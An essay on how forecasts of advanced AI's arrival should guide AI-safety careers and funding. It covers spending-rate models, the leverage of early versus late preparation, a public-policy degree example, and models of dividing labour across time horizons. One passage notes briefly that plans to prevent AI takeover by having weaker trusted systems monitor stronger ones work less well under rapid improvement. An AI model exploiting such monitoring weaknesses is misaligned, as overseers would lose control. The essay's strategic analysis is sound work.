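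Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. The estimates don't support a stronger conclusion, because combining the lowest figures in the first model gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

A new forecast changes the probabilities in this model. If the odds of early arrival double, the relative value of preparing for it doubles too, provided that nobody else changes what they work on. But other people read the same forecasts. If enough of them move to the same work that the effort ratio falls from 10 to 5, the two changes cancel out and the relative value is 3.3 again.

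The dividing line also needs to move. Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as by 2035, a line he called somewhat arbitrary, and every median the AI Futures Project has published since April 2025 falls before then. Someone using the model today might compare arrival before 2029 with arrival afterwards.

### How fast to spend money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. In the model, research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster and gets more expensive as more people compete for it.

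Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For each arrival date, the model multiplies the probability of that date by the chance of success if AI arrives then, and applies a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. It adds up the results and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

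Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. The best spending rates in the model were higher in every case. The table gives approximate averages for 2022 to 2030.

| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Earlier dates call for faster spending in every case, but the size of the increase varies widely. Moving the median arrival date from 2050 to 2040 raises the best spending rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Moving it from 2040 to 2030 raises the rate by 7 points if safety is easy and 27 if it is hard. The S-shaped curve probably explains much of the difference. If the problem is hard and AI is decades away, the funder does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving is no use if AI is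 close.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor handling of research by other people. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending might delay AI, and accounts only roughly for AI speeding up safety research. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admitted thinking about some of them for only five minutes. The input for the community's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

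*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes an alternative version of its model about the community's capacity instead of its money. In that version, the hardest work begins after the single most likely arrival year. A commenter on the paper's forum version asked whether this result was a reason to reject the model altogether. The result is less odd than it sounds, because most forecasts have a long tail, so AI will probably arrive after the most likely year, and a growing community can do more by then.

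When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate fell to between 4% and 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. A funder who is unsure of the other inputs should therefore respond much less sharply to an early median arrival date than the table suggests.

An earlier, simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave even lower spending rates. Shorter timelines still meant faster spending, but the best rate never went above 5% a year. It was 5% when the median arrival date was ten years away, and it peaked at 3% when the median was 2050. When the median was a century away, the funder spent nothing for the first 50 years.

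Much of the gap between the two models probably arises because the simpler one gives the funder credit for money left over after AI arrives safely. In an earlier draft of that model without this credit, the funder spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. So with AI about a decade away, how much a funder should spend may depend more on whether it has other uses for the money than on the exact arrival date.

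Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the later model to calculate the value of a better forecast to a funder choosing between two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. When the funder went from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other, changing her spending plan to match raised the chance of success by 20% to 40% of its previous level, depending on the direction. She gained almost nothing by changing her plan when her confidence shifted by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when her confidence in the earlier date rose from 40% to 60%.

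## Is work aimed at early arrival worth more?

To choose between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival, a researcher needs both a forecast and an estimate of her leverage, meaning how much good her work would do in each case. Even if she thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive after 2029 as before, she should prepare for early arrival if her work would do three times as much good in that case. Delaney notes that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage, and the few published figures on leverage are mostly guesses.

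### Reasons to prepare for early arrival

If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks, so each of them contributes more. The size of this effect depends on how fast the field is growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put growth at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. If the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, five more years of growth would divide the value of each person's work by 2.6 at the lower rate and by 3.7 at the higher one. Governments and large philanthropists may also join in, which would reduce that value further. But growth could slow. A straight line fits the non-technical numbers well, and a field that adds the same number of people every year grows by a smaller percentage each year.

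People can also plan better for an early arrival. Greenblatt argues, as summarised in a post on Multiplier, that if AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which political leaders will be in power. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, who wrote the January 2026 Forethought note on leverage, add that the AI safety community currently has unusual influence. Many of its members work at or with the leading companies, so those companies are fairly likely to adopt its methods. The community would lose some of that influence if governments took over AI development or Chinese companies took the lead.

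Wrongly preparing for early arrival may be easier to correct than wrongly preparing for late arrival. As Delaney points out, someone who makes the first mistake has time to make a new plan, while someone who makes the second does not. This argument works well for technical researchers, who can take their skills to another problem, but badly for movement building. If a movement grows by 20% a year, starting it four years late makes it about half as large in every later year.

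### Does more danger mean more leverage?

People often add that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and MacAskill and Taylor think it probably would be. If AI research is easy enough to automate soon, the step from there to superintelligence is likely to be quick too. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use trusted weaker systems to monitor stronger ones, which works less well when the stronger systems improve very fast. On the other hand, today's models learn from human writing, which seems to make it easier to train them to respect human values. A later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

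But help isn't always worth more when the danger is greater. Delaney lists two arguments that start from the level of danger and reach opposite conclusions. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, it would probably happen mostly in cases where AI arrives unusually early, so people should prepare for those. If catastrophe is very likely, the early cases may be nearly hopeless, so people should prepare for the later ones, where humanity still has a chance.

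Both arguments can be right for different people. If a given amount of work reduces the odds of catastrophe by the same small percentage whatever the starting odds, it reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). That amount is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%.

An optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. This gives 0.16 and 0.05, so her work does more than three times as much good in the early case. A pessimist who puts the chances at 99% and 80% gets 0.01 and 0.16, so his work does 16 times as much good in the late case. So two people who agree about when AI is likely to arrive can disagree about which dates to prepare for. Jurkovic estimates the chance at about one in two if nobody slows AI down. That is near the top of the curve, so on this model it supports his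 focus on the next year.

### Reasons to prepare for late arrival

A late arrival gives resources time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Their evidence, given in a footnote to the forum version of their note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, is that the number of people grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and the money they had committed grew by 37% a year to reach $46 billion in 2021. But $16.5 billion of this came from the failed exchange FTX, and without it the money grew by 24% a year.

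In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make the movement more likely to collapse. He also expected growth to level off once the people who were easiest to reach had joined.

Growth in the field also favors work aimed at early arrival, because each person will make up a smaller share of the total later on. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work done today also attracts more work later, and the two effects cancel out. The shortage of people is therefore a good reason for a researcher who works alone to prepare for early arrival, but a much weaker one for someone who trains others.

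Understanding also improves with time. MacAskill and Taylor note that some important dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, have had thorough public analysis only in the last few years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord gives a Cold War example. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to see. Ord thinks people find ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and he complains that many of those who call an AI treaty unverifiable have thought about it for less than a day.

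Some work has to be done in stages, one after another, and Delaney suggests that certain international agreements may be like this. Ord was less sure how much this sequencing matters for research, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Much of the field is also still junior and would have more influence in 2035 than in 2027. A later arrival would also come under a different American president, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them. Ord expects that mass unemployment could eventually make slowing AI down popular with voters.

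In the interview, Ord accepts that work on early arrival has special advantages, but he doesn't think everyone should stick to projects with quick results. The risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half. He thinks this loss matters little if the project would do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

He is right about projects that good, even if leverage is three times higher in the early case. Suppose AI has an even chance of arriving within five years. A quick project that does 3 units of good if it does and 1 unit if it doesn't is worth 2 units on average. A five-year project does no good in the early case, so it must do 4 units in the late case to match. One that does 10 units is clearly better than the quick project, but one that does 2 units is worse. In January, Ord worried in *Propose a debate topic* (2026)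 that the community had stopped making such comparisons, writing that its hedge against early arrival had become "more of a full-on bet".

### The future that a takeover would destroy

MacAskill and Taylor argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, which the usual argument leaves out. If P is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future if people do avoid it, the total value is P × V. They measure V on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve.

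People can therefore help in two ways. Reducing takeover risk raises P, and each percentage point is worth more when V is high. Other work raises V, for example by preventing coups or improving public debate, and is worth more when P is high. MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI companies might fully automate AI research:

- **By the end of 2027:** One of today's leading American companies gets there first, in a world much like the present one. The safety community has plenty of money from its investments in AI companies but no time to spend most of it well.
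- **By the end of 2035:** The United States is still more likely to lead, but China has a substantial chance, and new companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI.
- **By the end of 2045:** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have the help of human-level AI for some time before superintelligence arrives.

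Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2027. Outreach to school pupils and support for junior politicians are much more valuable if it arrives later. Building a safety community in China is also much more valuable in that case, since it would take a long time, and it matters more if China leads.

To estimate V, each of them guessed the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming that the world had avoided an AI takeover and cleared the earlier ones. V is the product of the four chances. Each cell in the table gives the figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

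| Hurdle | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
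| **Value of the future (V)** | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

For the first row, Taylor estimates that if AI research is automated by 2027, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everybody else, with a 22% chance that a small group would then seize power. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, with a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. Together these make a total risk of about 24%. For 2035, the American figures fall to 55% and 10%, while China's chance of an advantage rises to 30%. The total risk falls only to about 20%, and most of it now comes from China.

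MacAskill's values for V are far lower than Taylor's, but both are highest in the 2035 scenario. V is 1.29 times as high there as in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as high on MacAskill's. So cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

Taylor and MacAskill also put V higher for 2035 than for 2045, by factors of 1.93 and 1.58 respectively. But Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her factor to about 1.75.

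These ratios depend mostly on the least certain guesses. MacAskill and Taylor name the risk of extreme power concentration as the main drawback of an early arrival, but moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the first row by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The third and fourth rows together add 25% for Taylor and 47% for MacAskill. Some of that increase also reflects concentrated power, since a world run by 100 people is less likely to include anyone with good values. Taylor calls her numbers in the third and fourth rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about his in the fourth.

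### What this implies for workers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have enough extra effect in the early scenario to make up for the lower value of the future. The field's growth supports this. At 21% a year, the field would be 4.6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each person's effect shrank in proportion, the advantage of working in the smaller field would easily outweigh a 1.5-fold difference in the future's value.

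A researcher who could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and 1 point in the 2035 scenario would do 1.55 times as much good in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or 1.3 times as much on MacAskill's. She should prepare for 2035 only if she thinks that scenario is more likely than the 2027 one by more than that factor.

For funders, MacAskill and Taylor favour scenarios closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before an early arrival, because new organisations need time to start and new researchers need training. With more time, funders could also pay for AI workers. Once AI can do a job, a funder can hire as many copies as it can afford, all equally skilled. The money expected from Anthropic's staff fits this argument, since many of them can't give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. In the 2027 scenario,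 that leaves at most about nine months to spend the money.

This advice is consistent with Cook and Corlouer's finding that an earlier median date calls for faster spending. Cook and Corlouer ask how fast to spend when AI could arrive on any of many dates, while MacAskill and Taylor ask on which of those dates a dollar does the most good. A funder can spend faster because of an early forecast and still do most of its good in the cases where AI comes later than expected.

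For work that improves the future after a takeover has been averted, they tentatively recommend planning for something like 2045. The world is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one, the same improvement to the future after that point would be worth a third more in the late one. They don't know whether that improvement would be easier or harder to achieve by then, because people would understand the problems better but would probably have less influence over the companies or governments building AI.

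MacAskill and Taylor don't put much weight on their numbers. They first expected the future to be best if AI came late, because an early arrival looked so chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered how much more likely China would be to lead by then. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the early scenario first. They think the main lesson is that people should count V at all.

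The advice for direct workers is also out of date. The note said that work to prevent takeover had the most leverage if AI arrived in 2 to 10 years, and that direct work did best at the shorter end of that range. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note appeared, and is now about thirteen months away. Leverage can't keep rising as the date gets closer, because eventually too little time is left for the work to have any effect.

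### A master's degree in public policy

A difference in leverage can reverse an ordinary career decision. Trevor Levin, who wrote the Multiplier proposal about basing timelines on when people make the most important decisions, shows this with the example of a master's degree in public policy. Levin is a programme officer working on American AI policy at Coefficient Giving. He was himself studying for a joint law and public policy degree at Harvard, and says he probably won't return to the master's after his current four years of leave.

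In the example, a student would be at university from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effect equals seven, so the two options are equally good. When Levin replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree is slightly better.

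He then weights the years by the importance of the decisions people will make in them, using Greenblatt's rough figures: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. The student would miss the first 15% but gain 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%, so the case for the degree is stronger.

Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage. He multiplies the importance before 2029 by three and the importance after 2036 by one third, and leaves the middle two periods unchanged. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. He calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". By taking the degree, the student would now lose 44% and gain only about 17%, so she should go straight to work.

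The table shows the results for weaker multipliers. The last column gives how much more effective the degree would have to make her for the options to tie.

| Multipliers before 2029 and after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Boost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 1.5 and 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | 50% |
| 2 and 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | 67% |
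| 3 and 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 100% |

With a boost of 40%, the degree is the worse choice whenever the first multiplier is above 1.2, so Levin's conclusion holds even if the difference is much smaller than threefold. The second multiplier doesn't affect the choice, because he assumes that the degree makes no difference after 2036.

That assumption matters because Greenblatt places 40% of the importance after that year. If the degree kept its full benefit, it would be the better choice until the early multiplier reached about 1.8, with the later multiplier falling to match. It would still be the worse choice on Levin's own figures. Two of his other simplifications favour the degree. He assumes that the student wouldn't get better at her job during two years of work, and that her work in 2027 and 2028 wouldn't affect decisions after 2028, though a law she helped to pass in 2028 could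 easily affect decisions in 2031.

The multipliers come from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff that asked a slightly different question. Levin says they may be totally wrong, though he thinks the arguments for stronger multipliers are about as good as those for weaker ones. The field's growth is a rough check. The middle of 2027–2028 is five years before the middle of 2029–2036, and five years of growth at 21% to 30% a year would divide the value of each person's work by 2.6 to 3.7. A multiplier of three is therefore plausible for a policy worker who doesn't recruit or train others.

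A new forecast could also make the degree the worse option, even without any adjustment for leverage. This would happen if the share of importance before 2029 rose from 15% to just over 18%, at the expense of the years after 2036. Levin published his proposal in June, and anyone who substantially shortened their timelines in November has probably passed that threshold.

Levin leaves room for taking a master's, since a graduate can use the degree in whatever situation she finds if nothing decisive happens before 2029. He is more doubtful about research aimed at late arrival, because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then. In *Proposal for "Timelines to what"*, his summary of the post, he recommends the method for decisions about AI timelines in general.

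### Planning for the 30th percentile

Delaney suggests a simpler rule, which is to focus on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. He finds it hard to weigh all the considerations but thinks the reasons to prepare for early arrival are a bit stronger. The 30th percentile was early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, about a year before his median, and is around 2033 on Ord's forecast, five years before his.

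Levin's method can be used to test the number. With his multipliers, half of the leverage-adjusted importance comes before early 2030, but only 22% of the unadjusted importance does, so using them means planning for the 22nd percentile. Multipliers of 2 and 1/2 give about the 33rd percentile, and 1.5 and 2/3 give the 40th. Delaney's rule therefore corresponds to an early multiplier of about 2.2, which is reasonable for someone who finds the case for early arrival only a bit stronger. However, these are percentiles of decision importance, while Delaney's are percentiles of AI's arrival.

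The rule works badly as a deadline. In the earlier example, a group was choosing between a quick briefing for legislators and a six-year research programme. The original forecast gave AI a 5% chance of arriving within one year and a 40% chance within six. The 30th percentile was between four and five years away, so a group that rejected any work that would finish later would have chosen the briefing, even though the programme was worth almost twice as much. Delaney himself says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all possible arrival dates.

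The rule also stops being useful when forecasts become very short. In November, every forecaster in Lifland and colleagues' update gave AI at least a 35% chance of matching top experts before 2028 if nobody slowed it down. Their 30th percentiles therefore all fall in 2027 or earlier. An official who can change a policy in three months can plan for that date. A student halfway through a doctorate can do very little by then, so she would do better to plan for the earliest date by which her work could have an effect.

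## How should a community divide its people and money across time horizons?

A community should usually plan for several time horizons at once, because the best choice for one member stops being the best after enough other people have made it. Individual members, such as an official who can act within three months or a student who needs three years, can each plan for one.

Suppose 100 researchers work on AI risk, 50 on projects that help if AI arrives early and 50 on projects that help if it arrives late. Their forecast then moves from a 50% chance of early arrival to 60%. Any one of them would now do more good by working on early arrival, because that work is 1.5 times as likely to matter. But all 50 people on the late side can reason the same way, and if they all move, nobody will be preparing for late arrival, which still has a 40% chance.

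The reasoning works for one person because her move hardly changes the size of either group. As more people switch to working on early arrival, each new person there adds less, and each person still working on late arrival becomes more valuable. At some point an extra person would add the same value to either group, and everyone else should stay where they are.

### How many people should move?

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumed logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of effort adds the same value. If p is the chance of early arrival and n of 100 researchers prepare for it, while the rest prepare for late arrival, the total value is p × log(n) + (1 − p) × log(100 − n). One more person on early arrival adds about p/n, and one more on late arrival adds about (1 − p)/(100 − n). The two gains are equal when n = 100p, so the shares of researchers should match the probabilities. If the forecast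 of early arrival rises from 50% to 60%, ten people should move from late-arrival to early-arrival work.

If value grows with the square root of the group's size, returns diminish more slowly and more people should move. The ratio between the two groups should equal the square of the odds. A 60% chance of early arrival means odds of 1.5 to 1, which gives a ratio of 2.25 to 1, or 69 of 100 people on early arrival. With constant returns, the hundredth person adds as much as the first, so everyone should prepare for whichever outcome is likelier.

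The last column of the table shows how many researchers would have to leave the community to do as much harm as ignoring the new forecast and keeping 50 people on each side.

| Returns | Value of one more person after a group doubles, compared with before | Best number on early arrival at 60% | Loss from staying at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% | 60 | 2 researchers |
| Square root | 71% | 69 | 4 researchers |
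| Constant | 100% | 100 | 17 researchers |

With logarithmic returns, overreacting can be much worse than doing nothing. If 45 people moved instead of ten, leaving five to work on late arrival, the community would lose as much as if 43 of its 100 researchers had quit.

There are some reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument from one problem of unknown difficulty to a field of many problems. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving also treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, an extra dollar is worth 77% as much after spending doubles. If work on AI risk followed the same curve, 25 people should move.

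Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that this happens when lines of research differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can tell which are best. They then do the best work first, leaving little of value for anyone who joins later.

A funder can get a rough idea of how quickly returns diminish from the applications it rejects. It could estimate how good the last project it funded would be if it doubled its budget for one horizon. If that project would be about half as good as the last one it funds now, returns are roughly logarithmic. If it would be nearly as good, returns diminish more slowly, and a new forecast should move much more money.

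If work on early arrival has three times the leverage of work on later arrival, the community should triple the weight it gives early arrival in its starting split. With logarithmic returns, a community of 100 people should then assign 75 to early arrival when the chance of that outcome is 50%, and 82 when it is 60%. A rise from 50% to 60% should therefore move only seven people.

The other adjustment is for people who will join later. Suppose 50 newcomers will join in time to help prepare for late arrival. The community should then divide up 150 people instead of 100. If early arrival has a 50% chance, 75 of today's 100 people should prepare for it, and if the chance is 60%, 90 should. But newcomers can't do work that has to start now, such as building a movement. The community also shouldn't make both adjustments in full, because much of the argument for higher leverage already depends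 on more people joining later.

Ord applies logarithmic returns to the related problem of how much to work on questions that AI may answer before anyone needs the answers. If a question has a 50% chance of becoming redundant, he would give it half as much total work as an equally important question with no such risk. At 90%, he would give it a tenth as much. If 100 researchers were split among three equally important questions with risks of 0%, 50% and 90%, about 63 would work on the first, 31 on the second and 6 on the third. Ord thinks chances above 90% are hard to justify, partly because people outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems, and partly because new ideas need time to win acceptance.

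### What philosophers learned from rival theories

Scientists face a similar problem when two methods compete. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can look for the structure of an important molecule either by using X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem" because only model-building could have solved it.

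In his simplest model, a method's chance of success with n people is P × (1 − e^(−kn)), where P is its chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people help. If the total workforce is N, and P₁ and P₂ are the values of P for the better and worse methods, the best number of people on the better method is (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k. The community should divide its labour whenever ln P₁ − ln P₂ is smaller than kN. This condition is easier to meet when the workforce is large, extra people help quickly, or the two methods have similar values of P.

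Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed. That assumption fits AI horizons fairly well, since AI can't arrive both early and late. The table applies his formula to 100 researchers.

| Researchers needed to reach half of a method's potential | Best number on a method that is twice as promising | Number who should move when a forecast goes from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
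| 14 | 57 | 4 |
| 69 | 85 | 20 |
| 139 | 100 | 41 |

Even a large change in the forecast should move very few people if a small team can do most of the useful work for each horizon. But if each horizon has more useful work than the whole field could do, the community should adjust its allocation to follow the forecast closely.

The formula assumes that the first few people help most. Some work needs a critical mass of people before it achieves much, and Kitcher used an S-shaped curve for this. He found that a community should still divide its labour if it has enough people to develop both methods fully, but should put everyone on the better method if it has too few to develop even that one fully. A group of six might therefore do best to choose one horizon, even when the whole field should cover several.

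Kitcher also found that selfish scientists can divide their labour better than scientists who each choose the most promising method. If a prize goes to whoever finds the structure, some chemists will join the less crowded method, where their own chance of winning is higher. In the first row of the table, suppose the methods have a 60% and a 30% chance of success with unlimited labour. If all 100 chemists use the better method, their chance of success is 60%. Prize-seekers would settle with 72 on the better method and 28 on the other, which gives an 81% chance, compared with 83% for the best division.

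Researchers also have to find out which approach is better, and they may give up on one too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this risk in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the basic model with doctors choosing between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each prescribes the drug she thinks is better and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to.

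If every doctor sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can lead them all to abandon it and stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected them. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more likely to end up with the better drug, because some doctors kept using it. Stubborn doctors had a similar effect. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected could stay divided long after the evidence should have settled which drug was better, so Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity only for a time.

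Having fewer connections helped substantially only when groups were small, had little data, and faced two options that were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations and found that, with ten doctors, the benefit fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% success rate, fully connected groups found the better drug 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while sparsely connected groups always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

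Temporary diversity was needed in all the models they discuss. They suggest getting it from people who keep exploring an unpopular option, or from higher standards of evidence, instead of from people who ignore each other's data. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve a team's solutions work by keeping several options open for longer.

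The standard historical example of too much communication is also doubtful. Philosophers have often said that after a 1954 study found no bacteria in 1,180 people, doctors abandoned the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and lost about 30 years as a result. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before the study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the theory by then. They add that other examples may be hard to find.

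Zollman's model applies better to whether a line of research works than to when AI will arrive. The doctors in his model learn about the new drug only if somebody prescribes it. Similarly, if everyone leaves agent foundations because AI's arrival looks close, nobody will find out whether that research would have succeeded. Evidence about when AI will arrive, however, comes in whichever horizon safety researchers choose. AI safety is a small field with often ambiguous results, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that early consensus does the most harm under those conditions.

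### Who should work on which horizon?

A community that decides ten people should move must also decide which ten. Delaney wants people to specialise by position, whatever their forecast, with those in key government roles and staff at the AI companies concentrating on very early arrival.

A community can use the allocation model to decide who should respond to a new forecast. Just after the forecast rises to 60%, work on early arrival is worth 1.5 times as much as work on late arrival for someone equally good at both. Someone who is twice as good at work on late arrival should therefore keep doing it. People who are about equally good at both should move first, such as an experienced engineer who could either monitor current models or work on a longer research programme. As they move, the ratio falls from 1.5 towards 1, and fewer of the others have reason to follow.

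Most people's choice of horizon shouldn't change when the forecast moves by ten percentage points. A high-school student can do little before 2028 whether the chance of early arrival is 50% or 60%, and an adviser whose minister leaves office in 2028 can do little after that.

### Is the present division about right?

Nobody seems to have measured how the field now divides its effort. Delaney suggests measuring it, and one of his readers proposed a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The table would show which projects are useful for almost any arrival date, and where leverage is high but few people are working.

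In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the field is probably underrating work that needs five or more years to pay off. He thinks governments, academics and the wider public do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but people who specialise in AI risk may do too little to take advantage of it arriving late. He bases this on seeing many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Appeals are also a poor guide to how many people answer them.

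In Levin's example of a master's degree, 44% of leverage-adjusted importance fell before 2029. He said he wasn't sure that the field's current division was far from his numbers. With logarithmic returns, his numbers would put 44 of 100 researchers on decisions before 2029 and the rest on later ones. Ord forecasts a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and tripling the weight of that chance would put a similar number, 43, on early arrival. Levin and Ord might agree about the ideal division and disagree only about how close the field is to it.

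A February 2026 survey gives some idea of what leaders in the field would change. The published results cover 59 attendees of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security who allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people, so the date is later than it would be for office work alone.

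Survey respondents said whether people working on existential risk should give each kind of risk more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| Making the future better if humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to take power. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving more resources to work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards giving that work less. The survey came nine months before the METR report. If many respondents have since come to expect AGI sooner, the average response could now favour more resources for work on misaligned AI.

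In a separate question, 58 respondents chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

These results are weak evidence about how the field should divide its resources. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with fairly similar views and had recommended essays arguing for more work on human power grabs, though the organisers doubted that the essays had much influence. The wording also left it unclear whether total resources were fixed, and a respondent who thought every area should grow would answer differently from one who thought money for one area must come from another. And the survey asked about risks and fields, not time horizons, which can vary widely. Corporate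 advocacy might produce results in months, while relations between China and the United States could take decades to improve.

### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

Coefficient Giving has to divide money among causes as well as horizons. It uses "worldview diversification", which means setting separate budgets for several sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an outlook that includes animals. They differ in values, standards of evidence and how soon results are expected.

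Separate budgets limit the damage that a bad AI forecast can do. If a funder ranked every project on a single scale, a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 might move most of its global health money to AI. If the forecast then moved back to 2035, some of the health organisations might no longer exist. When global health has its own budget, its staff don't have to defend their funding against AI forecasts every quarter.

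Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder (then called Open Philanthropy), set out the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He introduced it with questions that evidence may never settle, such as how much chickens matter compared with people. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for dividing the money. Under some basic assumptions, doing so maximises expected value. People with different values would probably agree to it if they didn't know in advance whose values would end up with the most money. And a funder with staff in many causes can change direction more easily if its best guess changes.

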